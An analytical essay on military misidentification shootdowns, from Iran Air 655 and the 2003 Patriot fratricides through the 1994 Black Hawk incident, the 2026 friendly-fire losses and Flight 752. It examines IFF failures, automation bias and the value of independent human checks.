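On the day of the attack, President Ronald Reagan called it "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). That evening, the ship's report still described the target as a descending F-14. Fogarty's investigation later corrected these errors but found no negligence. Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the reports of a descent, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

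Crowe blamed Iran most, because it had started the gunboat fight and let an airliner fly into it. The control tower had failed to warn the pilots. But critics ask why Vincennes was so close. Ding places the ship inside Iranian territorial waters, although the crew's warnings to the airliner gave its position as international waters. Some analysts blamed the captain's aggressiveness, according to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*, and Iran maintains that the United States had repeatedly provoked its forces. If the critics are right, the captain's earlier decisions partly caused the shortage of time that excuses his final one.

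Rogers might have been able to wait a little longer. According to the intelligence given to the ship, an F-14 would have had to come within 2 miles to drop ordinary bombs. The airliner was about 75 seconds from that range when Vincennes fired. But Rogers believed F-14s could also carry Maverick missiles, which have a range of up to 13 miles. A pilot firing a Maverick has to keep the target in sight, and visibility that morning was 8 to 10 miles. Waiting would have increased the risk to the ship, but how much depended on whether the aircraft carried Mavericks.

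Ding also objects that military inquiries tend to examine the crew and neglect those who designed and bought the equipment. This is only partly fair to the Flight 655 inquiry, since both Fogarty and Crowe recommended changes to the displays. Earlier testing of the equipment was also flawed. Congress's auditors found that crews in Aegis trials could work out roughly when and from where a test target would come. Those trials therefore could not show how a crew would cope with an unexpected airliner.

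Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

### The Tornado, March 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

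John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system can work in two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator approves (a human in the loop), and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop). Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless aircraft fly there, whereas Patriot has to work in airspace crowded with them.

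Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's IFF query received no reply, and the crew fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), traced the error to several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, but the cockpit gave no warning, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without IFF. They flew the published route home,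 whose planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

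The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, but a Mode 1 query would have helped only if the fault on the Tornado had left that mode working.

The Americans attributed the shootdown more to the aircraft. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command said that the failed IFF had caused the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed their rules of engagement but judged those rules too weak to prevent such an error.

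### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computers could still select targets, but no missile would fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April a battalion's computers showed an incoming ballistic missile. The officer in charge of the engagement told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor's own radar seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

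NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation found instead that two batteries had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. If he is right, examining the target more closely could not have helped, because the track they were examining did not belong to the F/A-18.

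The order that removed the extra check sounded like an order to prepare, so the check failed. If each launch had needed separate approval, the officer would have had to say whether he wanted to fire.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. Crews had engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage. With the two attacks on friendly jets, there were 11 engagements, about 18 per cent of them against the wrong target.

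The Board blamed three weaknesses. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Data links and computers did not combine data from different radars, which left a Patriot battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, with displays, software and training suited to heavy missile attacks. In this war, Iraq fired only a few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

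Rare errors matter more at that scale, as in the base-rate example at the beginning. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there had been 2 million opportunities and the system had misclassified one in a million, it would have flagged two friendly aircraft as hostile. The Board recommended fixing IFF, giving returning aircraft protected corridors, and letting operators oversee and control more of Patriot's actions.

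The Air Force took a stricter approach during the war. After the F/A-18 was shot down, it withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, so each shot needed approval from an Air Force controller. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast to get approval, and thought the restriction had in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came to test this. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack may leave no practical alternative to letting the system fire automatically.

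### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's classification without checking it. It can lead people to act on a machine's false alarm or overlook a danger the machine did not flag. Even well-founded trust can lead to this bias, because a busy operator whose system has been right for months gets little practice at recognising when it is wrong.

In the Tornado shootdown, the Patriot crew accepted the computer's label of "anti-radiation missile" after a check that added little evidence. The computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the features for recognising a hostile missile, so the crew counted the same evidence twice when they treated it as confirmation.

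Flight 655 fits the definition less well. The identification supervisor did trust a reading from his equipment without noticing which aircraft it came from. But senior officers aboard Vincennes believed their colleagues' reports of a descent, which contradicted the computer's figures. They would have been less likely to fire if they had checked those figures, so telling the crew simply to trust machines less would have been poor advice.

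Training can reduce automation bias, but Hawley doubts it can eliminate the problem. Before the war, Patriot training had rewarded rote drills over judgement. The Army later taught crews how to question a classification and included cases like those of 2003, though it did not make the training much longer. Crews still made similar errors in tests when events departed from the script. An Army general described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through such long quiet periods. He concludes that a poorly trained crew leaves the machine in control even when the rules give the crew the decision.

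### What a second check is worth

The base-rate example left 15 flagged aircraft, 5 hostile and 10 harmless. Suppose a machine raised those flags, and a person then reviews each one using other evidence and catches 90 per cent of the wrong flags. Only one harmless aircraft is still flagged. If the person clears no hostile aircraft by mistake, the chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile rises from 1 in 3 to 5 in 6.

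Now suppose that the person reads the same display as the machine's own software. Some of the errors will look just as convincing to the person. If a share *s* of the wrong flags misleads both, and the person catches 90 per cent of the rest, the number remaining is

10 × (*s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*)).

| Share of the machine's errors that also mislead the person | Wrong flags left, out of 10 | Chance that a flagged contact is hostile |
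|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 83% |
| Half | 5.5 | 48% |
| 90% | 9.1 | 35% |
| All | 10 | 33% |

A person who has only the machine's information would benefit more from another radar's track, a flight schedule or a line to civil controllers than from taking more care. Even an independent reviewer would let some attackers through if they wrongly cleared one hostile aircraft in ten.

Adding people does not necessarily add independent checks. Three other crew members aboard Vincennes supported the petty officer's belief that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If four operators each had an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading the altitude, all four would misread it one time in 10,000. If three of them simply repeated what the first had said, the chance would be one in ten.

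### What carries over to combat between aircraft

Beyond visual range, a fighter pilot also sees the target as a labelled symbol, and the label often comes over a data link from someone the pilot cannot question at length. If an airborne controller has already called the contact hostile, the pilot's own IFF query may repeat a check the controller has made. A second threat can distract pilots, as the gunboats distracted Rogers, and directing uncrewed aircraft could add to their workload.

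Pilots can make this kind of error too. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

The automatic launch that killed White has no close equivalent in today's fighters, which normally require a human to authorise firing. His death is more relevant to what happens after launch, since air-to-air missiles with their own radar carry the same risk. The voice reports aboard Vincennes are less relevant to a single-seat fighter, where the pilot can read the target's height directly, although that pilot has no other crew member aboard to object.

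The largest difference between these cases and an air-to-air engagement is mobility. A Patriot battery under apparent missile attack cannot move out of the way in a minute, and a cruiser can do little to get away from an aircraft flying at 385 knots. A fighter can often turn away and look again later, although it may lose a good firing position or expose whatever it is protecting.

A fighter crew can also identify an aircraft by sight. Fogarty called this the only positive way to tell an airliner from a potentially hostile aircraft, and noted that the Navy had too few aircraft to do it continuously over the Gulf. The carrier USS Forrestal launched F-14s in the same minute that Flight 655 took off, but they were outside the Gulf and none reached the airliner in the seven minutes before the missiles hit.

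## Fighter pilots who shot down friendly aircraft, 1994 and 2026

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had flown past the helicopters in clear weather to look at them, which the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries could not do with their targets, but still mistook them for Iraqi helicopters.

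Friendly fire apparently brought down four American fighters in 2026, three over Kuwait in March and one near the Strait of Hormuz in December. The attacker may have been another aircraft both times, but the governments involved have published little, so the 1994 shootdown is still the best evidence on what a pilot close to the target contributes.

### Two helicopters the pilots did not expect

After the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition banned Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds there. The operation, Provide Comfort, had run for more than 1,000 days without a major accident before the 1994 shootdown. An AWACS radar aircraft watched the zone from over Turkey, and each day a pair of fighters searched it for intruders before other aircraft entered. Army helicopters were exempt from waiting for this search because they often flew to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone. Leveson,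 Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, an engineering study of the shootdown, that nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exemption.

That morning the two Black Hawks checked in with the AWACS, landed at Zakhu and took off again for Irbil, much deeper in the zone. They were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters. The F-15 pilots' schedule listed Black Hawk flights "as required", without times. Captain Eric Wickson led the pair, and his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, commanded the squadron.

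### A friendly reply that lasted one second

Two minutes after entering the zone, Wickson found a low, slow contact on his radar and queried it in two IFF modes. Mode I is unencrypted and has only 32 codes. The operation used one code inside the zone and another outside it, and the helicopters were still sending the outside code. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for Congress, reports that other Black Hawk pilots routinely did the same and said nobody had told them it was wrong. Mode IV is encrypted and much more reliable. Wickson's display showed a friendly Mode IV reply for about a second, then nothing for the remaining four or five seconds of the query. Later attempts, including one by May, brought no reply.

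Investigators never found out why the pilots' Mode IV interrogations of the two helicopters failed. Major General James Andrus, who led the Air Force's accident board, suggested in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board President's Opinion* (1994) that the pilots might have selected the wrong mode, mountains might have blocked the signal, or the helicopters' replies might have garbled each other. He attributed the missing Mode I reply to the helicopters' use of the wrong code.

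GAO considered that last conclusion a mistake. A later Air Force analysis showed that, at the settings Wickson described for some of his queries, the F-15 should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever its code. The AWACS was receiving such replies from the helicopters at the time. The operation's orders also named Modes II and IV as the main ways to identify friendly aircraft. The helicopters were sending the right Mode II codes, but Wickson had told May before the flight that the two of them would use Modes I and IV.

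The brief Mode IV reply deserved more weight than the pilots gave it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a pilot starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a helicopter is hostile, because he has heard of no friendly ones nearby. Suppose also that a friendly helicopter among mountains produces a momentary reply one time in five, and a hostile one does so one time in a thousand, because of an equipment fault. The reply then lowers the odds that the helicopter is hostile to about 1 to 2. If a hostile helicopter is sure to stay silent on the later queries and a friendly one does so half the time, the silence brings the odds back to about even, which is far too low to justify firing on a helicopter that is threatening nobody.

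The pilots who had flown the same two F-15s just before and after the shootdown reported no trouble with their IFF, such as frequent false replies that could have made it reasonable for a pilot to ignore this one. On the day of the shootdown, Wickson mentioned a positive Mode IV reply. Nine days later he told the accident board that it had lasted only a second, and called it an anomaly.

### Two passes of a few seconds

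Wickson then descended for a look that he told GAO lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds". He had stayed high as long as possible because he worried about ground fire, the mountains and other aircraft. He saw no Iraqi flag, and the helicopters were not behaving aggressively. He assumed they were Iraqi Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters, because they were in the middle of Iraq, though he acknowledged that Syria and Iran also flew Hinds. He also compared what he had seen with the silhouettes in a book of aircraft pictures he carried, and again concluded they were Hinds.

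The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on stub wings, where a Hind carries weapons. Leveson and colleagues found that none of the Black Hawk pictures used to train the F-15 pilots showed these tanks. The Army had supplied helicopter photographs taken from the ground, which were of little use to pilots looking down from a fighter.

Rough geometry shows how little a pilot can learn from such a pass. At 200 metres per second, a fighter covers 600 to 800 metres in 3 to 4 seconds. From 600 metres away, a helicopter 20 metres long spans nearly 2 degrees, about four times the width of the full moon, so its outline is easy to see. But the fuel tanks made the Black Hawks' outline misleading. A marking half a metre high spans only a twentieth of a degree, and a person with normal eyesight needs nearly twice that to read a letter on an eye chart. Andrus concluded that the pilots probably could not have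 seen the Black Hawks' markings at the speeds, heights and distances of these passes.

May flew past at a greater distance, for 2 to 3 seconds. Wickson had asked him to confirm the identification, and May answered "tally two". He later explained that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. A pilot would see two helicopters whether they were American or Iraqi, so the answer should not have changed the odds that they were Iraqi. The accident board nevertheless thought that Wickson could reasonably have taken the answer as confirmation. May did not tell Wickson that he had been unable to identify the helicopters, and he said to GAO afterwards, "We should have taken another pass."

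Wickson told the AWACS that he and May were about to attack, queried Mode I again and shot down the rear helicopter. May shot down the other on Wickson's instruction.

Neither pilot needed to hurry. The helicopters were flying south-east, away from the part of the zone set aside for the Kurds. The operation's mission director calculated that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled, and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. Even real Hinds would have posed almost no threat to an F-15 in flight. The harm of waiting, *M* in the firing threshold *W* / (*W* + *M*), was therefore close to zero, so the pilots needed to be nearly certain before firing.

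The task force commander attributed the F-15 pilots' haste partly to rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only shootdown. Two F-16s were due to enter the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, and he thought the F-15 pilots would have lost their chance if they had consulted anyone. Snook (2002), in *Friendly Fire*, puts more emphasis on the quick defensive reactions that fighter pilots practise until they become automatic, and on how rarely peacetime pilots get to fight. Neither explanation can be proved. Leveson and colleagues point out that the pilots' accounts from that day differ significantly from those they gave a week later, when they faced possible prosecution.

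### Silence from the radar aircraft

Controllers aboard the AWACS knew that the Black Hawks had left Zakhu and were flying east. Wickson reported his unknown contact to them twice. The first time, a controller replied that he had nothing on radar there. The second time, the controller did have a contact there, but neither he nor anyone else mentioned friendly helicopters. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Multiple Errors’ Cited in Iraq Copter Tragedy* (1994) judged that a warning passed between the controllers would almost certainly have prevented the shootdown.

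One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone, and another handled those inside it. Helicopters usually stayed near the border, so controllers had got used to leaving them with the en-route controller. That day, he thought the helicopters were still near the border. Their crew had given their destination by a code word, "Lima", which he did not recognise or look up.

Mountains then blocked the helicopters' signals, and the H that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the display. A surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the missing track. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. About seven minutes before the shootdown, the AWACS began to receive IFF returns from the helicopters again, first intermittently and then continuously for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters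 and helicopters were too close together on the display for the crew to tell them apart.

Snook attributes the failure to hand over the helicopters partly to a broken computer terminal, which had forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues doubt this, because controllers did not normally hand helicopters over even when they sat side by side. They put more weight on this habit, which had been safe as long as the helicopters stayed near the border.

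The crew was also badly prepared. Its members had never flown together and had done only one of the two required simulator sessions, with some people missing. According to Andrus, their commander had flown once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. The Air Force sent experienced instructors along to help new crews with such problems, but at the critical time one was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to the rest area, where he read and napped.

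### The officer who could have stopped the attack

Another officer aboard the AWACS, the Airborne Command Element, acted for the operation's air commanders and had authority to stop an engagement. Pilots had to report to him whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, so that senior officers had time to check what it was. Wickson and May did not call him. He overheard their radio exchange with the controllers but did not intervene, because he did not think they had committed to an attack. He was considering whether the helicopters were bait for an Iraqi ambush, and later said he had no idea the pilots would act so quickly.

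Andrus wrote that Wickson had acted within the rules of engagement. His board's report cited a former commander's testimony that the officer in this post had no authority to make decisions, but GAO found that testimony wrong. About a week before the shootdown, another officer in the same post had ordered F-15 pilots to break off an attack on an Iraqi aircraft because he had worked out that it was outside the zone and suspected a trap. The pilots did not respond to several calls and obeyed only when he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base. That evening some of them asked him whether he was a "combat player". The director of air operations supported the officer and told the F-15 detachment that the officer's word was final.

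On that occasion, the officer farther from the target had made the better decision. GAO thought it hard to predict whether a call to his colleague would have saved the Black Hawks. The call would at least have slowed the pilots down, and the colleague was aboard the same aircraft as the controllers who knew about the helicopters.

### Two services, two chains of command

The Army planned the helicopter flights and the Air Force planned the fighter sweeps. Only the head of the whole task force had full authority over both. The Army sent weekly schedules that lacked detail, and its daily updates arrived too late for the next day's orders. Its helicopter detachment had not sent anyone to the Air Force's weekly planning meeting for three or four months. A reorganisation in 1991 had abolished the post that linked the two staffs, and nobody had replaced it.

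The F-15 squadron did not have the helicopter schedules. The F-16 squadron had obtained them on its own initiative, because its pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet Black Hawks. The task force commander, an active F-16 pilot, saw the schedules at F-16 briefings and assumed that every squadron had them.

The F-15s also used a jam-resistant radio mode that the Black Hawks lacked. Written orders told F-15 pilots to switch it off when talking to certain other aircraft, but did not list the Black Hawks. The helicopters were on a different frequency as well. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars on to them and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but they did not get the radios for this until after the shootdown.

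Snook uses the term "practical drift" for the way daily habits gradually move away from written rules. Each unit adapts its procedures to its own work, and nothing goes wrong until two units have to work together and each expects the other to follow the rule book. This describes the planners and controllers well. It is less of an excuse for the pilots, who could fly a second pass without help from any other unit. An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 mistakes, but some mattered far more than others.

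Within a day, commanders began to tighten the rules. They added helicopter times to the daily schedule and required every aircraft to confirm a working Mode IV reply before entering the zone. They also had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades so that pilots could recognise them from above.

### What happened to those held responsible

The Air Force investigated 14 officers and tried one, Captain Jim Wang, the AWACS's senior director, for dereliction of duty. The court-martial acquitted him. Ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling.

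An inquiry officer advised against charging AWACS officers with negligent homicide because he regarded the pilots' misidentification as a separate act that the controllers could not have foreseen. The Air Force charged May with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. The investigating officer at his hearing concluded that Wickson had probably announced the attack before May said "tally two", which would mean Wickson had already relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The Air Force dropped the charges. Wickson was not charged, and he testified at May's hearing with immunity for his testimony.

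Each of these decisions had a legal argument behind it, but no court convicted anyone. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing on the shootdown, the Air Force's chief of staff announced further penalties. He disqualified both pilots from flying duties for three years and three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years. May later retired as a major, one grade below the rank he had held.

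### Kuwait, March 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against countries around the Gulf. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, when it was still 1 March in Washington. All six crew members ejected and survived. About a month later, a surface-to-air missile shot down one of the pilots again, this time over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026).

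US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down three US F-15s during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Air defences can include fighters as well as missile batteries, and Central Command did not specify which had fired.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the episode soon suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. According to the defence news site TWZ (2026), three sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single F/A-18 had shot down all three jets with three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ could not confirm this but thought it fitted the evidence. Video showed one F-15E falling with its tail fins missing and its engines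 on fire, as if a small heat-seeking missile had hit it from behind. Such a missile can home in without a radar signal, so the crews may have had no warning.

An Iranian account followed in June. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, describes a state television interview with three men who said they had flown two F-5 fighters to Kuwait at less than 50 feet (15 metres) and bombed an American base. They claimed the raid confused the Kuwaitis so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s. The men hid their faces and had an obvious motive to claim the credit. They also dated the raid to the second day of the war, 1 March, which was the day before the F-15Es went down on the morning of 2 March, Kuwaiti time, unless the men were using American dates. Central Command listed Iranian aircraft among the attackers, so part of the story could be true.

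Central Command said in March that it was investigating the cause of the losses. In December, the Associated Press's *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) still attributed them to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggests that no public finding had replaced the first statement.

If a fighter pilot did fire, it is not known whether the pilot sent an IFF query, whether the F-15Es' equipment was on, or whether anyone on the ground had called them hostile. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally query an aircraft and, if they get no friendly reply, go and look at it. He found the case "perplexing" because allied pilots train in procedures meant to prevent such mistakes. He also thought that an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft and that a silent transponder alone would not have justified an attack.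 The defenders had reason to be nervous, since a drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

If one pilot did shoot down all three, a single misidentification may have led to all the losses. Someone who has decided that one jet in a formation is hostile will probably assume the same of the others, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "guilt by association".

### The Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

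On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman, and rescuers recovered its pilot in good condition. Two days later Central Command stated in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iran had launched several drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). A full investigation has begun.

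The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced the same day that "incorrect targeting" is now the official term for friendly fire. He defined it as friendly units engaging American or allied forces. That definition implies that another aircraft engaged the F-16, but the military has not made clear whether anything hit it. A missile may have struck the jet, or the pilot may have ejected after losing control while trying to evade one. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) describes the F-16 as shot down, which goes further than Central Command's wording.

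Pitas and Lang (2026) report in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that Iran's armed forces said another American F-16 had fired the shot, while the semi-official news agency Mehr gave a conflicting account. Central Command's statement does not identify the type of the other aircraft, the weapon, or the person who approved the attack, and it does not explain how the F-16 came to be targeted. None of these accounts attributes the 2026 losses to AI, and there is no public evidence that software made either decision to fire.

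### What the cases imply for an airliner

| | Iraq, April 1994 | Kuwait, March 2026 | Strait of Hormuz, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | Two F-15 pilots | "Kuwaiti air defenses"; one F/A-18 in press reports | Another American aircraft |
| Drones and missiles | None reported | Iranian attacks under way | Iranian attacks shortly before |
| Pressure of time | Very little | Probably high | Not known |
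| Others in the airspace | Army helicopters, with an exemption | American jets and Kuwaiti defenders | American forces and merchant ships |
| IFF | One brief friendly reply | Not known | Not known |
| Visual check | Two passes of 2 to 4 seconds | Not known | Not known |

Drones and missiles probably made the decisions in 2026 harder. A defender who has to stop a drone before it reaches a base has less time to look, and knows that some of the contacts are hostile. The F-15 pilots of 1994 faced no such attack, but they still fired within minutes instead of using the extra time to check.

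A proper visual check would protect an airliner better than it protected the Black Hawks. An F-15 cannot fly slowly enough to stay beside a helicopter, so each look lasts only seconds. It can fly alongside a jet airliner for minutes, at a height where the ground is no danger. In good light, an airline's name in letters 2 metres high is readable from 600 metres. The pilot who intercepted Korean Air Lines Flight 902 reportedly recognised the airline's logo, but his commanders overruled him.

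The check gives no protection if the pilot never makes it. Airliners do not answer encrypted military queries, so a pilot would get the same lack of reply that misled Wickson and May. A pilot who expects drones or enemy fighters may fire from beyond visual range, or from behind at dawn, before the windows and markings are visible. The consequences would also be worse, because airliner passengers do not have ejection seats as the F-15E crews and the F-16 pilot did.

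A pilot's expectations affect identification at least as much as eyesight does. Wickson and May believed that no friendly helicopters were in the zone, so they judged the helicopters they saw poorly to be hostile. A pilot who has been told that the airspace is closed to civil traffic could make the same mistake about an airliner that took off late or strayed from its route. Civil controllers would usually know about the flight, but their information would have to reach the pilot through military controllers. In 1994 the military controllers knew about the helicopters but did not tell the pilots.

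## Airliners hit when communications or navigation failed, 2020 and 2024

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. By Iran's account, the operator had tried to consult his command post, but the message never arrived. On 25 December 2024 Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 lost satellite navigation near the Russian city of Grozny, almost certainly because Russian forces were jamming it to stop Ukrainian drones. A Russian missile then damaged the aircraft so badly that it crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

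Missiles fired from the ground hit both airliners, but fighter pilots also depend on radio and data links to identify aircraft and get permission to fire, so similar failures could mislead them.

### The launcher west of Tehran

At about 02:00 Tehran time on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It was retaliating for the American drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected a counterattack, so the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's political system, placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran. Some stood under the flight paths of the city's international airport, according to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a forensic report that draws partly on classified intelligence.

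The United States did not attack that night, but the commander of the Guard's aerospace force, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, later said the air defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times and warned every unit. The crews were therefore expecting missiles, although every aircraft leaving the airport was harmless.

The launcher that hit Flight 752 was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and a range of 12 to 16 kilometres. Its display shows true directions only if the crew has aligned the system with north. Iran's investigators concluded in their final report that this one was misaligned by 105 degrees. Their interim report had put the error at 107 degrees, according to DW.

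The airport lay south-east of the launcher, at a bearing of roughly 135 degrees. Adding the 105-degree misalignment gives 240 degrees, so the airliner would have appeared in the south-west, the direction of Iraq. It was flying north-west, at roughly 315 degrees, but on the display it would have seemed to fly north-east, at 60 degrees (315 plus 105, minus a full circle), as a missile from Iraq might. The interim report gave the false direction as 52 degrees in its text and 56 on a map, according to Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*.

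Missile experts told the Canadian team that the misalignment should not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or hidden that it was climbing. A climbing contact is more likely to be an airliner leaving an airport than a cruise missile nearing its target. However, the team could not establish how precisely the display showed height.

The operator may also have had few other ways to recognise an airliner. Russian IFF equipment and civil transponders use different radio bands, so the launcher may have been unable to read the airliner's replies. The Tor-M1 has a camera that might have picked out the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, unless lights near the horizon interfered. Iran has not disclosed whether the operator used the IFF equipment or the camera.

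### Forty-three seconds

The airliner took off at 06:12, almost an hour late because the crew had unloaded some baggage to reduce the plane's weight. The table gives the Iranian account of what followed.

| Tehran time | Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | 0 | Operator detects the airliner and begins to assess it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | 23 | Operator reports it to the command post, but the message does not get through |
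| 06:14:39 | 43 | Operator fires without having received an answer |
| 06:14:56 | 60 | First missile explodes near the airliner |
| 06:15:09 | 73 | Operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | 267 | Airliner hits the ground |

Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the timeline, the operator had 43 seconds in all, including 20 after he tried to report the contact. Even 43 seconds is only about a fifth of the time the captain of the Vincennes had before firing on Flight 655.

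The operator could probably have stopped the attack after launch. A Tor-M1 steers its missile by radio commands, and the experts said he could have ended the guidance at any point in the 17 seconds before the first explosion. He then had another 13 seconds before the second launch. By Iran's account, he saw that the first missile had not destroyed the target and fired again. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* reports that Iran's investigators thought the second missile probably did no damage. The Canadian team could not determine its effect.

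A Tor-M1 usually has a crew of three or four. Iran has not explained what the others were doing.

### Where Iran and Canada disagree

Both governments accept that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target and that nobody ordered the attack, but they disagree about how much of the fault was his.

| Question | Iranian account | Canadian assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the launcher misaligned? | The crew made an error when moving it 100 metres at 04:54 | Misalignment is likely, but such a short move does not normally require realignment |
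| Was its radar on before 06:07? | No, the launcher was on standby | Probably yes, given the high alert |
| Did the operator contact his command post? | He tried, but its recordings contain no message | No evidence confirms that he tried |
| What blocked the message? | Jamming or an overloaded network, according to Hajizadeh | No evidence of jamming; overload is more likely, if there was an outage at all |
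| Did he have approval to fire? | No | Nothing contradicts Iran's claim |
| What caused the shootdown? | The operator's series of errors | Those errors, failures by his superiors, and the decision to keep the airspace open |

The standby claim matters most for judging the operator's superiors. Eight airliners left the airport between the attack on Iraq and the departure of Flight 752, four of them after 04:54. If the radar was on and misaligned, those four would also have seemed to come from Iraq, and the rules would have required the operator to consult his command post about them. The Government of Canada concludes that his superiors very likely missed several chances to notice the error.

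That conclusion is plausible but not proved, because nobody fired on the earlier flights. His superiors may have identified them for him, in which case contact with command protected four airliners and failed only for the fifth. Alternatively, the launcher may really have been on standby, and he never saw them. The launcher's recorders might show which happened, but Iran has not given the Canadian team access to them.

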